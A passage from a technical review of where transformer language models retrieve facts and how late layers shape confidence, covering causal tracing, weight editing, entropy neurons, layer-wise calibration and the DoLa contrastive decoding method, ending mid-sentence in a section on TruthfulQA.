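These results distinguish between a model retrieving a fact and the answer becoming readable at the final position, which a readout at that position alone can't do. A model retrieves a fact when some component adds the answer, or enough information to determine it, to a vector at any position. The answer becomes readable at the final position when decoding the vector there gives it a high probability. The two events can happen at different positions and many layers apart.

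The gap between them follows from how attention works. Let $T$ be the final position and $s$ the last subject token. One attention head at layer $k$ writes to the final position

$$\sum_{i \le T} A_{Ti}\, W_k\, h_i^{k-1},$$

where $A_{Ti}$ is the weight that the final position gives to position $i$, $h_i^{k-1}$ is the vector there after the previous layer, and $W_k$ is the head's own matrix. (As before, this leaves out the rescaling.) Suppose an MLP at layer 15 added a vector $m$ for "Seattle" at the subject position. Then $h_s^{k-1}$ includes $m$, and a head at layer 32 writes $A_{Ts} W_k m$ to the final position. A logit lens at layer 24 of the final position shows no sign of Seattle, and the layer contrast with layer 24 counts the whole contribution as new. Yet the MLP retrieved the fact nine layers below the supposedly ignorant layer.

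Meng and colleagues' editing experiment shows this dependence. They changed one weight matrix in a middle MLP of GPT-2 XL so that the model would state a false claim, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Across 7,500 such edits, the new answer became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. The weights of all the later layers stayed the same, but any contribution those layers had made to the old answer now went to the new one.

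A late rise in an answer's probability therefore doesn't show where the fact is stored. The model may have retrieved it in the middle layers, but later layers may also store part of it, because a head's matrix $W_k$ may do more than copy. If the subject vector only identifies a Finnish town and $W_k$ turns "Finnish" into "Finland", part of the association is in the head.

Failing to find "Olympia" at the final position of a middle layer therefore doesn't show that late layers add the fact, even with a perfect lens, because the answer may already be present at "State". To support that claim, a researcher would have to search every position, or block the answer's transfer to the final position and see whether the late layers could still produce it.

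DoLa could still benefit from a late transfer of facts to the final position. If the early distribution comes from a layer below the transfer, the contrast includes the transferred information, wherever the model stored it. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of attention at the final position peaks about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The same relative depth in LLaMA-7B would be around layer 21, so some of DoLa's candidate layers for TruthfulQA would come before the transfer and others after it. If DoLa picked layer 28, the subtraction would remove much of the transferred fact along with the rest of the early prediction.

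The transfer may also bring wrong answers. The enriched vector for "Washington State" presumably contains both Seattle and Olympia, so both could arrive together, which would fit the curves Da Silva and colleagues found.

### Evidence that late layers contribute

Geva and colleagues found the best evidence that some factual associations are in the late layers themselves. For each case where attention wrote the answer, they projected the heads' matrices into the vocabulary, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. They then checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring outputs for any token of the subject's name. It was for at least one head in 30.2 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J.

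In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. One head linked "iPod" with "Apple", and another linked "Chicago" with "Illinois" and "Helsinki" with "Finnish". Seven heads each wrote the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their matrices contained hundreds of such pairs. Because these heads do more than copy, some of the model's knowledge is in its upper half, although in attention and not in the MLPs that researchers usually describe as its memory.

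The method tests the matrices on plain token embeddings, whereas a working head receives subject vectors that many layers have modified. A pair in the matrix shows that the head could make the link, but not that it did so for a particular prompt. Many of the pairs are also broad associations between a place and its people or language. These would help a model name a plausible country for a Finnish company, but wouldn't help it choose between Olympia and Seattle.

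MLPs sometimes write the answer at the final position too. By the same top-token test, at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41 per cent in GPT-J. In some cases an attention layer had already written the answer, so the MLP may only have strengthened it, but in others no attention layer passed the test. Even for the older models, it is therefore a simplification to say that MLPs recall the fact and attention moves it to the final position.

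Chuang and colleagues support late storage most directly by citing the knowledge neurons that Dai, Dong and colleagues found in BERT's topmost layers. Dai and colleagues identified these neurons by gradient-based attribution, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each neuron. Meng and colleagues used the same method to find and edit neurons in GPT-2 XL, with little success. The new answer ranked above the true one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent with no edit. They also found that integrated gradients, a related method, gave scattered maps that showed neither the importance of the last subject token nor the role of the middle MLPs. So the upper-layer result may not hold in GPT-2 XL.

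Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated an earlier study of prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training. A typical prompt includes an instruction to redefine a fact, states that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeats that sentence up to the company's name. The model can continue with "Apple", the answer from training, or "Google", which it can copy from the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither token's logit changed much in the first 15 layers, and the last layer alone supplied about half of each token's final logit.

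The last layer contributes a lot, but it raised the score of "Google" about as much as that of "Apple", so it doesn't favour the true answer. The model can also copy a word from its prompt without recalling a stored fact. The increase may only make the model more confident, or it may raise every token's score equally and leave the predictions unchanged.

The reading may also be misleading. The formula that Dotsinski and colleagues give applies the unembedding to the intermediate vector without normalising it. If they also skipped normalisation in their readings, a sudden growth in the vector's size at the last layer would be enough to raise both logits. They did not remove any layers to test their effects. They describe the jump as hard to explain and suggest the tuned lens as one way to investigate it.

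### Why a successful edit may not reveal where a fact is

Meng and colleagues treated their edits as a test of the tracing results. If a middle MLP stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. They model the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key, the activity that a subject produces inside the MLP, to a value, the vector the MLP adds to the stream. The edit replaces $W$ with

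$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's key, $C$ records how keys vary across ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The new value $v_*$ makes the model give the new answer, and the update disturbs other keys as little as possible. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and those in the middle layers generalised best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. Edits to late attention mostly led to superficial repetition of the new answer.

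The agreement between the two maps is encouraging, but the way $v_*$ is chosen weakens the argument. The researchers use optimisation to find a vector that makes the rest of the model produce "medicine" when the MLP writes that vector after "Curie". Success shows that the layers above will act on such a vector, but not that the original fact came from the same matrix, because an edit could change the answer without being made where the fact was stored.

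According to Geva and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where localisation methods put it. Tracing therefore identifies which vectors carry information about the subject in the unmodified model, while editing tests where new weights can control the output. For the same reason, the failure to edit knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL doesn't prove that those neurons held no facts.

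Meng and colleagues' method and ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer both made the new answer more probable than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, so the main success rate does not distinguish them. Fine-tuning also succeeded in 87.9 per cent of rewordings. The methods differed in their effect on similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. The true answer remained more probable for 75.4 per cent of these after Meng and colleagues' edits and for 40.4 per cent after fine-tuning, compared with 78.1 per cent in the original model.

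Even precise edits disturb other facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, still describe a few intermediate MLP layers as the main site of factual associations. They took the vector at the last subject token after the highest of these layers and measured how similar it was for pairs of facts. This similarity predicted how much editing one fact would disturb the other, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. The facts didn't have to be related in meaning. At these layers, facts seem to share directions in the vector rather than occupy separate slots.

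The choice of prompts creates another difficulty. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the earlier study's prompts for GPT-2 small and found that more than half were about vehicles or electronics. Most of these asked which company made a product whose name began with the company's name, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Nintendo DS Lite". When researchers trace such a prompt, restoring the subject also restores the word "Honda", so the model can recover the answer without using a stored fact.

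For prompts about arts and entertainment, which seldom contain the answer, the logit lens showed no strong sign of the answer at the subject position in GPT-2 small. This doesn't refute the causal experiments, because the lens could have missed an answer encoded in a format it can't read. But the prompts came from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built and Geva and colleagues also used. Averages over CounterFact may overstate the importance of the subject position unless researchers exclude prompts that contain the answer.

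### When several layers move together

Causal experiments often change several adjacent layers at once, because changing one has too little effect to measure. This can make many small contributions look like a single site of factual recall. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a clear case of this in LLaDA-8B. Unlike the models above, LLaDA fills in masked words and can use the text on both sides of them.

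Guo and colleagues masked the subject to corrupt the input, then restored ten adjacent layers at a time. The effect at the subject tokens had two peaks, one at layers 0 to 8 and another at layers 18 to 25, and both came mainly from MLPs. When they tested single layers, only attention in layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. No single MLP in either range exceeded about 0.03. They concluded that the late peak, which could be mistaken for a second place where the model retrieves facts, was an artefact of adding up small, redundant effects.

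The single-layer test doesn't support this conclusion alone, because the early MLPs are just as weak one at a time. The better evidence comes from restoring or blocking whole groups of layers at the subject tokens:

| Intervention | Whole layers | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|
| Restore layers 0 to 8 | 0.946 | 0.917 |
| Restore layers 18 to 25 | 1.012 | 0.207 |
| Restore layers 0 to 8, hold layers 18 to 25 corrupted | 0.019 | 0.148 |

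Restoring whole late layers works because it inserts vectors that already include everything the early layers wrote. Restoring only what the late MLPs write recovered about a fifth of the effect, compared with more than nine-tenths for the early MLPs. The last row shows that the information has to pass through the late layers to reach the output, so Guo and colleagues describe those layers as a conduit.

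"Conduit" may be slightly too strong a word, because once the early layers are restored, the later MLPs receive good input and run normally, so the early layers' score includes their work. The late MLPs also have a share of 0.207 on their own. The results show that the early layers supply most of what recall needs, and that the late peak in the original map exaggerated the later layers' role.

The same study shows that a model can retrieve a fact at different layers from those where the fact becomes readable. Between roughly layers 1 and 24, restoring the subject's vector recovered 70 to 90 per cent of the effect, while restoring the one at the masked answer position recovered almost nothing. The two recovery curves crossed between layers 25 and 28, and after that only the answer position mattered. A readout at the answer position would have shown the fact only in those last few layers. Guo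 and colleagues saw a similar late shift to the answer position in Dream-7B, a separately trained model of the same kind.

Unlike LLaMA, these models process text in both directions, so attention in layer 0 can bring the relation to the subject even when the relation comes later in the sentence. In LLaDA, allowing the subject to attend only to the relation's words preserved 84 per cent of that layer's attention effect. A left-to-right model can't bring the relation to the subject when the subject comes first, so it may need to do more of the selection in later layers.

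The warning about windows also applies to the older experiments. Meng and colleagues' separate results for MLPs and attention come from windows of ten layers. Geva and colleagues blocked attention over nine layers, and when they blocked the relation's words in GPT-2 XL for only one layer, the prediction hardly changed. The main peak at layer 15 is more reliable because it came from restoring one vector at a time, but each vector contains the accumulated output of all the layers below it.

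### Tracing in newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models, using 100 correctly answered facts for each. In the GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the last subject token had strong effects, in line with the earlier work. In the Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had the strongest effects.

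Choe and colleagues' experiments on the Qwen models gave conflicting evidence about the role of early attention. Restoring early attention brought the answer back, but keeping it corrupted while restoring the rest barely reduced the recovery. They attributed the second result to the method not fully suppressing attention. They then zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers and interpreted the results as confirming that early attention matters more. Another possibility is that early attention mainly combines the separate tokens of a name into one vector. Restoring it would then let the model identify the subject, and other components could supply the fact. Meng and colleagues had also noticed a larger role for early attention at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, so the pattern may not be unique to Qwen.

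The depth also depends on what the model has to recall. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics in GPT-J, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They expressed each rule as a formula, a verbal description and a numerical example. In LLaMA-3-8B, the MLP effects peaked around layers 7 to 9 for formulas and descriptions, and around layers 15 and 16 for numerical examples. In the other three models, they peaked at layers 2 to 5 for formulas and descriptions, and at layers 12 to 15 for numerical examples.

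Applying a rule to numbers requires calculation, which may explain why it draws on higher layers than stating the rule does. Wang and colleagues traced only MLPs, so their results don't show whether attention matters more in Qwen. But in all four models, the strongest effects were at the last subject token. In LLaMA-3-8B, even the later peak was only about halfway up the stack, well below the layers where Wei and colleagues found that the model's readable predictions start to resemble its final output.

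## Experiments on late layers: confidence, word frequency and output form

Causal tracing finds the layers where a model retrieves a fact, but it reveals little about what the last layers do to an already formed prediction. Researchers have studied these layers by switching off single neurons in the final layer, comparing each layer's probabilities with the model's accuracy, and applying layer subtraction to answers that a model gets confidently wrong. They found late components that change a prediction without adding a fact, but nobody has measured how much these components contribute to the layer contrast on names and dates.

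### Neurons that lower confidence

A neuron is one of the numbers in an MLP's larger internal space. The MLP multiplies the neuron's fixed list of output weights by its activation (its current value) and adds the result to the residual stream. In the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow this addition, so one would expect an important neuron there to raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others.

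Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined neurons that have unusually large output weights but, after the unembedding, add nearly the same amount to every token's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. Training penalises large weights, so a model should keep them only if they are useful. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons, because changing their activation affects the entropy of the output much more than the order of the tokens.

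The explanation involves directions that the unembedding almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. One can split the vector's space into 768 directions at right angles to each other and rank them by how strongly they affect the logits. The strength drops to almost zero at about the 755th direction, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so that remain. But the final normalisation divides the vector by its total size, and this includes the part that the unembedding ignores. If the rest of the vector has size $s$ and a neuron adds a component of size $m$ at right angles to it, the logits become

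$$z'(v) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+m^2}}\; z(v).$$

When $m$ equals $s$, every logit shrinks to 71 per cent of its value, so the ranking of tokens stays the same. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 4 nats, the gap shrinks to 2.8 nats and the probability of the more likely token falls from 98 to 94 per cent.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. If $\mathrm{TE}$ is the average change in the first measurement and $\mathrm{DE}$ is the average in the second, $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the fraction of the neuron's effect that depends on the divisor.

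An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the random neurons' effect, but it removed a large part of the entropy neurons' effect. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect depended on the divisor in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. In Pythia and Gemma the share was 30 to 40 per cent, so the neurons in those models act mostly on the logits directly.

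The strongest entropy neurons make the model less confident. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the strongest one in GPT-2 Small from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 7B had a similar effect.

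Repeated text gave the largest effect. The researchers fed GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens twice in a row, which makes the second copy very easy to predict. Limiting the same neuron during the second copy cut the output's entropy by up to 70 per cent. The neuron's activation dropped substantially when the researchers disabled the most important of the attention heads that detect repetition, which shows that these heads drive it. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this link and examines whether entropy neurons regulate how much a model copies from its prompt.

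An ideal entropy neuron can change which token DoLa picks, even though it can't change which token greedy decoding picks. It makes the residual vector larger, and this alone can reverse the order of two tokens in DoLa's contrast between layers. The resulting drop in confidence also lets more tokens pass the plausibility cutoff, which gives the contrast more chances to change the output.

Entropy neurons work through normalisation, so they should stop working in a model that lacks it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from GPT-2 by replacing the divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed number, one step at a time, and fine-tuning throughout. In GPT-2 Medium, they then set each of the three strongest entropy neurons in turn to its average activation. This raised the loss in the original model but had no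 effect in the model without normalisation. The loss rose much less in a copy that they fine-tuned with its normalisation intact than in the original, so fine-tuning caused part of the difference.

The result is nearly guaranteed by the mathematics, since a neuron in the last layer can only affect the output directly once the divisor is fixed. It does confirm that the direct effect of these three neurons is negligible. The altered model was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, and its calibration was worse. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large to be caused by the entropy neurons alone.

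The altered model predicted held-out web text almost as well as the copy with normalisation, with a loss of 2.76 compared with 2.74. The mechanism is unlikely to account for much of what the model's late layers contribute to prediction, because removing it raised the loss so little. However, a small average increase could hide larger effects on rare tokens such as names.

Baroni and colleagues also found a problem with dividing a prediction among layers. Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation's divisor fixed when it calculates each component's share. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared these shares with the change in the logits when they removed a head's output and recalculated the divisor. The two differed by 49 per cent of the average true effect. Attribution with a fixed divisor would also miss most of what entropy neurons do.

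### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues looked for a second group of neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs. They first noticed that when the model's output has high entropy, meaning it is uncertain about the next token, its predictions are closer to the tokens' frequencies in that text and so favor common tokens.

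They then defined a direction $v$ in logit space, in which each token's entry is its log frequency minus the average log frequency. As before, they set a neuron to its average and measured the change in loss. In the second measurement, they put back whatever the neuron's removal had changed along $v$. If $z$ are the original logits and $z^{-i}$ the logits without neuron $i$, the corrected logits are

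$$\tilde z = z^{-i} + \frac{(z - z^{-i})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\; v.$$

The researchers call a neuron a token-frequency neuron if its effect mostly disappears after this correction. Such a neuron works by making common tokens more or less likely as a group. They found these neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, and in the last two models the frequency direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect of the clearest examples. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the distance between the output distribution and the word-frequency distribution more than the token-frequency neurons did.

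When one neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M is active, the model becomes less confident and its output moves towards the token frequency distribution. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

This correction would show up in DoLa's contrast as a gain for rare words. If the neuron lowered each token's logit by 0.1 for every unit of log frequency, a name 100 times rarer than another would gain 0.46 nats relative to the other between the early and final layers. The neuron therefore gives the frequency explanation a concrete mechanism in the final layer, at least in small models. However, the experiments used ordinary web text, and Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering to future work. They also don't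 report token-frequency neurons in any LLaMA model.

### Confidence in the last few layers

The strongest entropy neurons lower confidence, yet in many models confidence rises steeply near the final layer, a process often called sharpening. *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from September 2026, tracks this rise in correct and incorrect answers. It compares five base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is at least 0.95.

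Each base model made 38 to 104 confident errors, and the tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. These multiples are uncertain because the preprint's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, one table lists 1,768 confident errors after tuning, and another lists 924. The increase is large in both, and part of it remained when the tuned models received prompts without chat formatting.

For Mistral-7B, the preprint uses the logit lens to measure the margin at each layer, which is the gap between the two highest logits:

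$$M_\ell = z_\ell^{(1)} - z_\ell^{(2)}.$$

Among confident answers, the margin stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then rose above 4 within about three layers. The margin followed nearly the same curve for right and wrong answers, and for the base and tuned models.

The choice of answers explains some of this. A token with a probability of 0.95 leads every rival by at least 2.9 nats, so almost all the answers in the comparison had to end with a wide margin. But the selection doesn't determine when the margin widens, and that hardly differed between right and wrong answers. A steep late rise, which is the pattern the layer contrast favors, is therefore poor evidence that a confident answer is true.

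The flat margins in the first 26 layers are harder to interpret because they come from the raw readout, which may fail to decode a preference that the vector already contains. In the preprint's main text, the final normalisation is applied before the unembedding, but a formula in the appendix leaves it out. If some readings were taken without this step, growth in the vector's size would also have widened the late margins.

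Post-training, the tuning that follows the initial training on text, makes wide margins more frequent. The preprint tested four successive versions of a Llama 3.1 8B model whose developers published each stage:

| Stage | Margin at the first answer token | Confident errors | Confident right answers (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 63 | 6.5 |
| After training on example answers | 1.47 | 258 | 13.3 |
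| After preference training | 1.78 | 621 | 21.3 |
| After training with checkable rewards | 2.02 | 852 | 24.6 |

Confident right answers became nearly four times as common, and confident errors nearly fourteen times as common. The margins in this table come from the final output, so they don't show which layers the training changed.

A different set of entropy neurons is unlikely to be the cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with almost the same weights. Post-training might still change how strongly these neurons activate, or change other parts of the model.

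*The Alignment Paradox* attributes much of the growth to the training objective. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, however large it already is. To remedy this, the preprint proposes limiting the gap, more strictly where the model was uncertain before the training.

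After eight rounds of standard preference training, Mistral-7B answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, made 2,409 confident errors and had an average margin of 4.38. With the limit, it answered 47.6 per cent correctly, made 1,559 confident errors and had an average margin of 3.78. After the first round of standard training, the model had answered 47.6 per cent correctly with an average margin of 3.61, so the later rounds made it more confident but less accurate.

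### Subtracting a layer from confident answers

The preprint also tested whether subtracting a layer could correct confident errors. It took 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers per model and tried 24 settings, which varied the layer, the weight and whether to normalise the early logits. The score was $z_L - a\,z_M$. A setting was acceptable only if it preserved at least 97 per cent of the right answers. The preprint gives results for eight settings:

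| Model | Layer subtracted | Early logits | Weight $a$ | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 31 | Raw | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | Normalised | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | Normalised | 0.5 | 7 | 23 | −16 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | Normalised | 0.5 | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 35 | Normalised | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
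| Qwen3-8B | 34 | Normalised | 0.5 | 8 | 89 | −81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | Raw | 0.2 | 2 | 198 | −196 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | Raw | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

According to the preprint, the best acceptable settings gained only 2 to 4 right answers on net. The setting with a net gain of 6 corrected the most errors but lost 8 per cent of the right answers. That loss would matter more in ordinary use, where confident right answers outnumber confident errors. At the rates in one of the preprint's tables, the tuned Mistral-7B would gain about 150 right answers and lose about 330.

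Subtracting a fifth of layer 35's raw logits in Qwen3-8B moved the right answer's median rank from 7 to 4,533, while doing the same with layer 24 was harmless. This collapse probably has little to do with facts. If "raw" means the preprint skipped normalisation, layer 35's logits may have been much larger than the final ones, so even a fifth of them overwhelmed the prediction.

The preprint tests a modified version of DoLa. Chuang and colleagues' original method uses full weight and a plausibility cutoff, which would leave most of these confident answers unchanged. The preprint's version seems to have no cutoff, since a cutoff would have prevented most of the losses. This makes it a harsher but more informative test of whether the difference between layers contains the right answer.

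Contrasting late-layer with early-layer logits doesn't seem able to correct most confident errors. In the final logits, the first token of the right answer was on average about 10 nats behind the wrong one. Its median rank was 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about well-known subjects, and 16 to 42 on PopQA, whose subjects are more obscure. To overcome such a gap, the contrast would need a very large difference in favor of the right token, but the late layers had mostly raised the wrong one.

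In the preprint, a similar subtraction was one of several remedies tested on a larger set of questions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct it removed 27 of 324 confident errors and preserved 97.1 per cent of the right answers. Some of this may be noise from the preprint's counting method. In a related comparison, greedy decoding with no remedy "removed" 3.7 per cent of the confident errors in Mistral-7B, and layer subtraction removed 6.2 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 3.2 and 3.4 per cent.

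The model does contain some information about correctness. In the preprint, simple classifiers trained on Mistral-7B's vectors could partly tell confident right answers from confident errors. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.81 at layer 31. Most of the information they could use was therefore present long before the margin widened. The classifiers may have relied partly on recognising famous subjects, which models tend to get right. Subtraction can only help by raising a particular token, and knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't identify the right one.

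### Calibration from layer to layer

The margin shows how confident a model is, and calibration shows whether that confidence is justified. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1, B_2, \dots$ by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

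*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) studied several open models on MMLU, an English multiple-choice test. It describes a "confidence correction phase" in the upper layers, where the model's confidence keeps changing after it has settled on an answer. It also identifies a small set of directions in the residual stream that affect calibration. Changing the vector along these directions reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. So on this task, researchers can adjust confidence separately from the choice of answer. However, MMLU answers are single letters, and a model may handle the name of a city differently.

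In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the question to other languages, using translated multiple-choice tests and models from eight families. They measured the probability that each earlier layer assigned to the model's final answer and compared it with how often the final answers were right. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in the late-intermediate layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a model built for many languages, and then got worse.

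The researchers used one set of questions to choose the layer with the lowest average error across 15 languages, then tested that layer on other questions. Using its probabilities instead of the final layer's reduced the calibration error from 22.4 to 14.3 per cent in LLaMA 3 and from 24.4 to 17.6 per cent in Aya.

A middle layer can look well calibrated even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In an overconfident model, the probability of the final answer goes from near zero in the early layers to above the model's accuracy at the last layer, so it must roughly equal the accuracy at some layer in between. LLaMA 3 was right 18 per cent of the time on arithmetic problems in Bengali, so a layer that assigned 18 per cent confidence to every answer would have had no calibration error. By one measure of confidence, the model's calibration error was 66 per cent at the last layer and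 1.6 per cent at layer 23.

AUROC helps to separate the two cases because it ignores the overall level of confidence. In Aya, which was overconfident in every language, AUROC was 0.67 at the chosen layer and 0.68 at the last, so the chosen layer's better calibration may come only from lower confidence. In LLaMA 3, AUROC was 0.71 at the chosen layer and 0.64 at the last, so the earlier layer was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. LLaMA 3 was also underconfident outside English, with average confidence of 36 per cent and accuracy of 43 per cent, so a steady rise in confidence can't easily explain why its best layer came before the last.

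In LLaMA 3, the last few layers seem to make confidence less informative about whether a non-English answer is correct. We would expect the opposite if those layers mainly added facts. But the printed formula in Zhou and colleagues' work applies the unembedding without the final normalisation. If their code did the same, the size of the vector at each layer would have affected all these comparisons.

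The benefit also depends on the task. On open-ended questions, using a single layer chosen in advance lowered LLaMA 3's average calibration error only from 24.4 to 24.2 per cent, and in English it raised the error from 15.5 to 25.0 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers share one representation across languages and that the final layer specialises in English output. They offer this as an interpretation that fits the data, but they did not test it by changing the final layer and measuring the effect.

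### The language of the answer

This interpretation builds on research into how models trained mostly on English process other languages. According to Zhou and colleagues, work by Wendler and others in 2024 suggests that the middle layers convert text into shared representations that often resemble English, and that later layers adapt these to the grammar and vocabulary of the output language. A model answering in German might therefore favour "Munich" at a middle layer and "München", the German name for the same city, at the final layer.

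The best-documented case of output form interfering with layer contrast is DoLa's poor performance on non-English tasks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report this in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* and attribute it to a language mismatch between the early prediction and the final one.

The mismatch can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in this invented example. A model has to name Germany's largest city in German. The early layer gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.50 and "München" only 0.001, because its predictions favour the English name "Munich". The final layer gives "Berlin" 0.80 and "München" 0.10. The layer contrast is 0.5 for "Berlin" and 4.6 for "München", and "München" passes the plausibility cutoff, so DoLa selects "München". Berlin has the lower contrast because its name is the same in English and German.

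Zhu and colleagues obtain the weaker prediction by skipping some of the bottom layers, rather than by reading it from an early layer. Their analysis suggests that the skipped layers are not specific to any language. The model still runs the upper layers, which should put the prediction in the right language. On reasoning tasks in 11 languages, their method substantially improved accuracy and worked better than earlier contrastive methods.

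That improvement supports their diagnosis, but skipping layers changes more than the language. The resulting model is weaker, but its output is in the form the unembedding was trained on, so skipping layers may also avoid some of the format problems of an early readout. A direct test would compare the two methods on words spelled the same in both languages, where a language mismatch should do little harm to the right answer itself.

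The mismatch can't explain much of the layer difference in English, the language of DoLa's original benchmarks, because an English answer needs no translation if the middle layers already lean towards English. The final layers may still choose between forms of an English answer, such as one starting with "The" or one starting with "Olympia". For multiple-choice tests, however, Gupta and colleagues found in patching experiments that models determine the kind of answer by about the middle layer.

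### How much of the late change is only confidence

Because confidence alone doesn't reorder tokens, any change in the top-ranked token must have another cause. For confident answers, *The Alignment Paradox* reports the average layer at which the logit lens first ranks the eventual first token at the top and keeps it there until the end:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base (32 layers) | 27.2 | 27.9 |
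| Mistral-7B, tuned | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base (36 layers) | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 35.4 | 35.3 |

In Mistral-7B, the top token is usually fixed about four layers before the end. A contrast between layer 30 and the last layer would therefore mostly capture growing confidence, while a contrast between layer 20 and the last layer would also capture changes in the top token. In the tuned version of Qwen3-8B, the top token is still changing in the last layer or two. Growing confidence alone can't explain this, unless the logit lens is inaccurate at earlier layers. A tuned lens could help check that, but the preprint used only the logit lens.

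The final layer's neurons can't account for most of the change either. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last MLP, but two or three layers before the end, the margin in Mistral-7B had already passed 4. Earlier attention or MLP layers must help raise it, and nobody has isolated their effect on confidence in the same way.

Researchers could measure how much the entropy and token-frequency neurons contribute to the layer contrast on facts by fixing them at their average activations while the model answers factual questions. They would then recalculate the contrast for right answers and for equally common wrong ones. If the contrast favoured the right answers before the change but not afterwards, these neurons would explain why it had favoured them. If it still favoured the right answers, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the late layers, or in the early prediction that DoLa subtracts.

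## Whether decoding benchmarks show that the difference carries facts

Chuang and colleagues' main evidence for DoLa is that it raises models' scores on tests of factual accuracy. The higher scores alone don't support the claim that late layers add facts, because other things could have raised them, including the scoring formula, the plausibility cutoff, the repetition penalty and a change in how often the model declines to answer.

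### What TruthfulQA and FACTOR measure

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model writes nothing. Researchers feed it a list of true and false answers to each question and add up the log-probabilities it gives to their tokens. An answer $a$ with $n$ tokens, following a question $x$, gets the score

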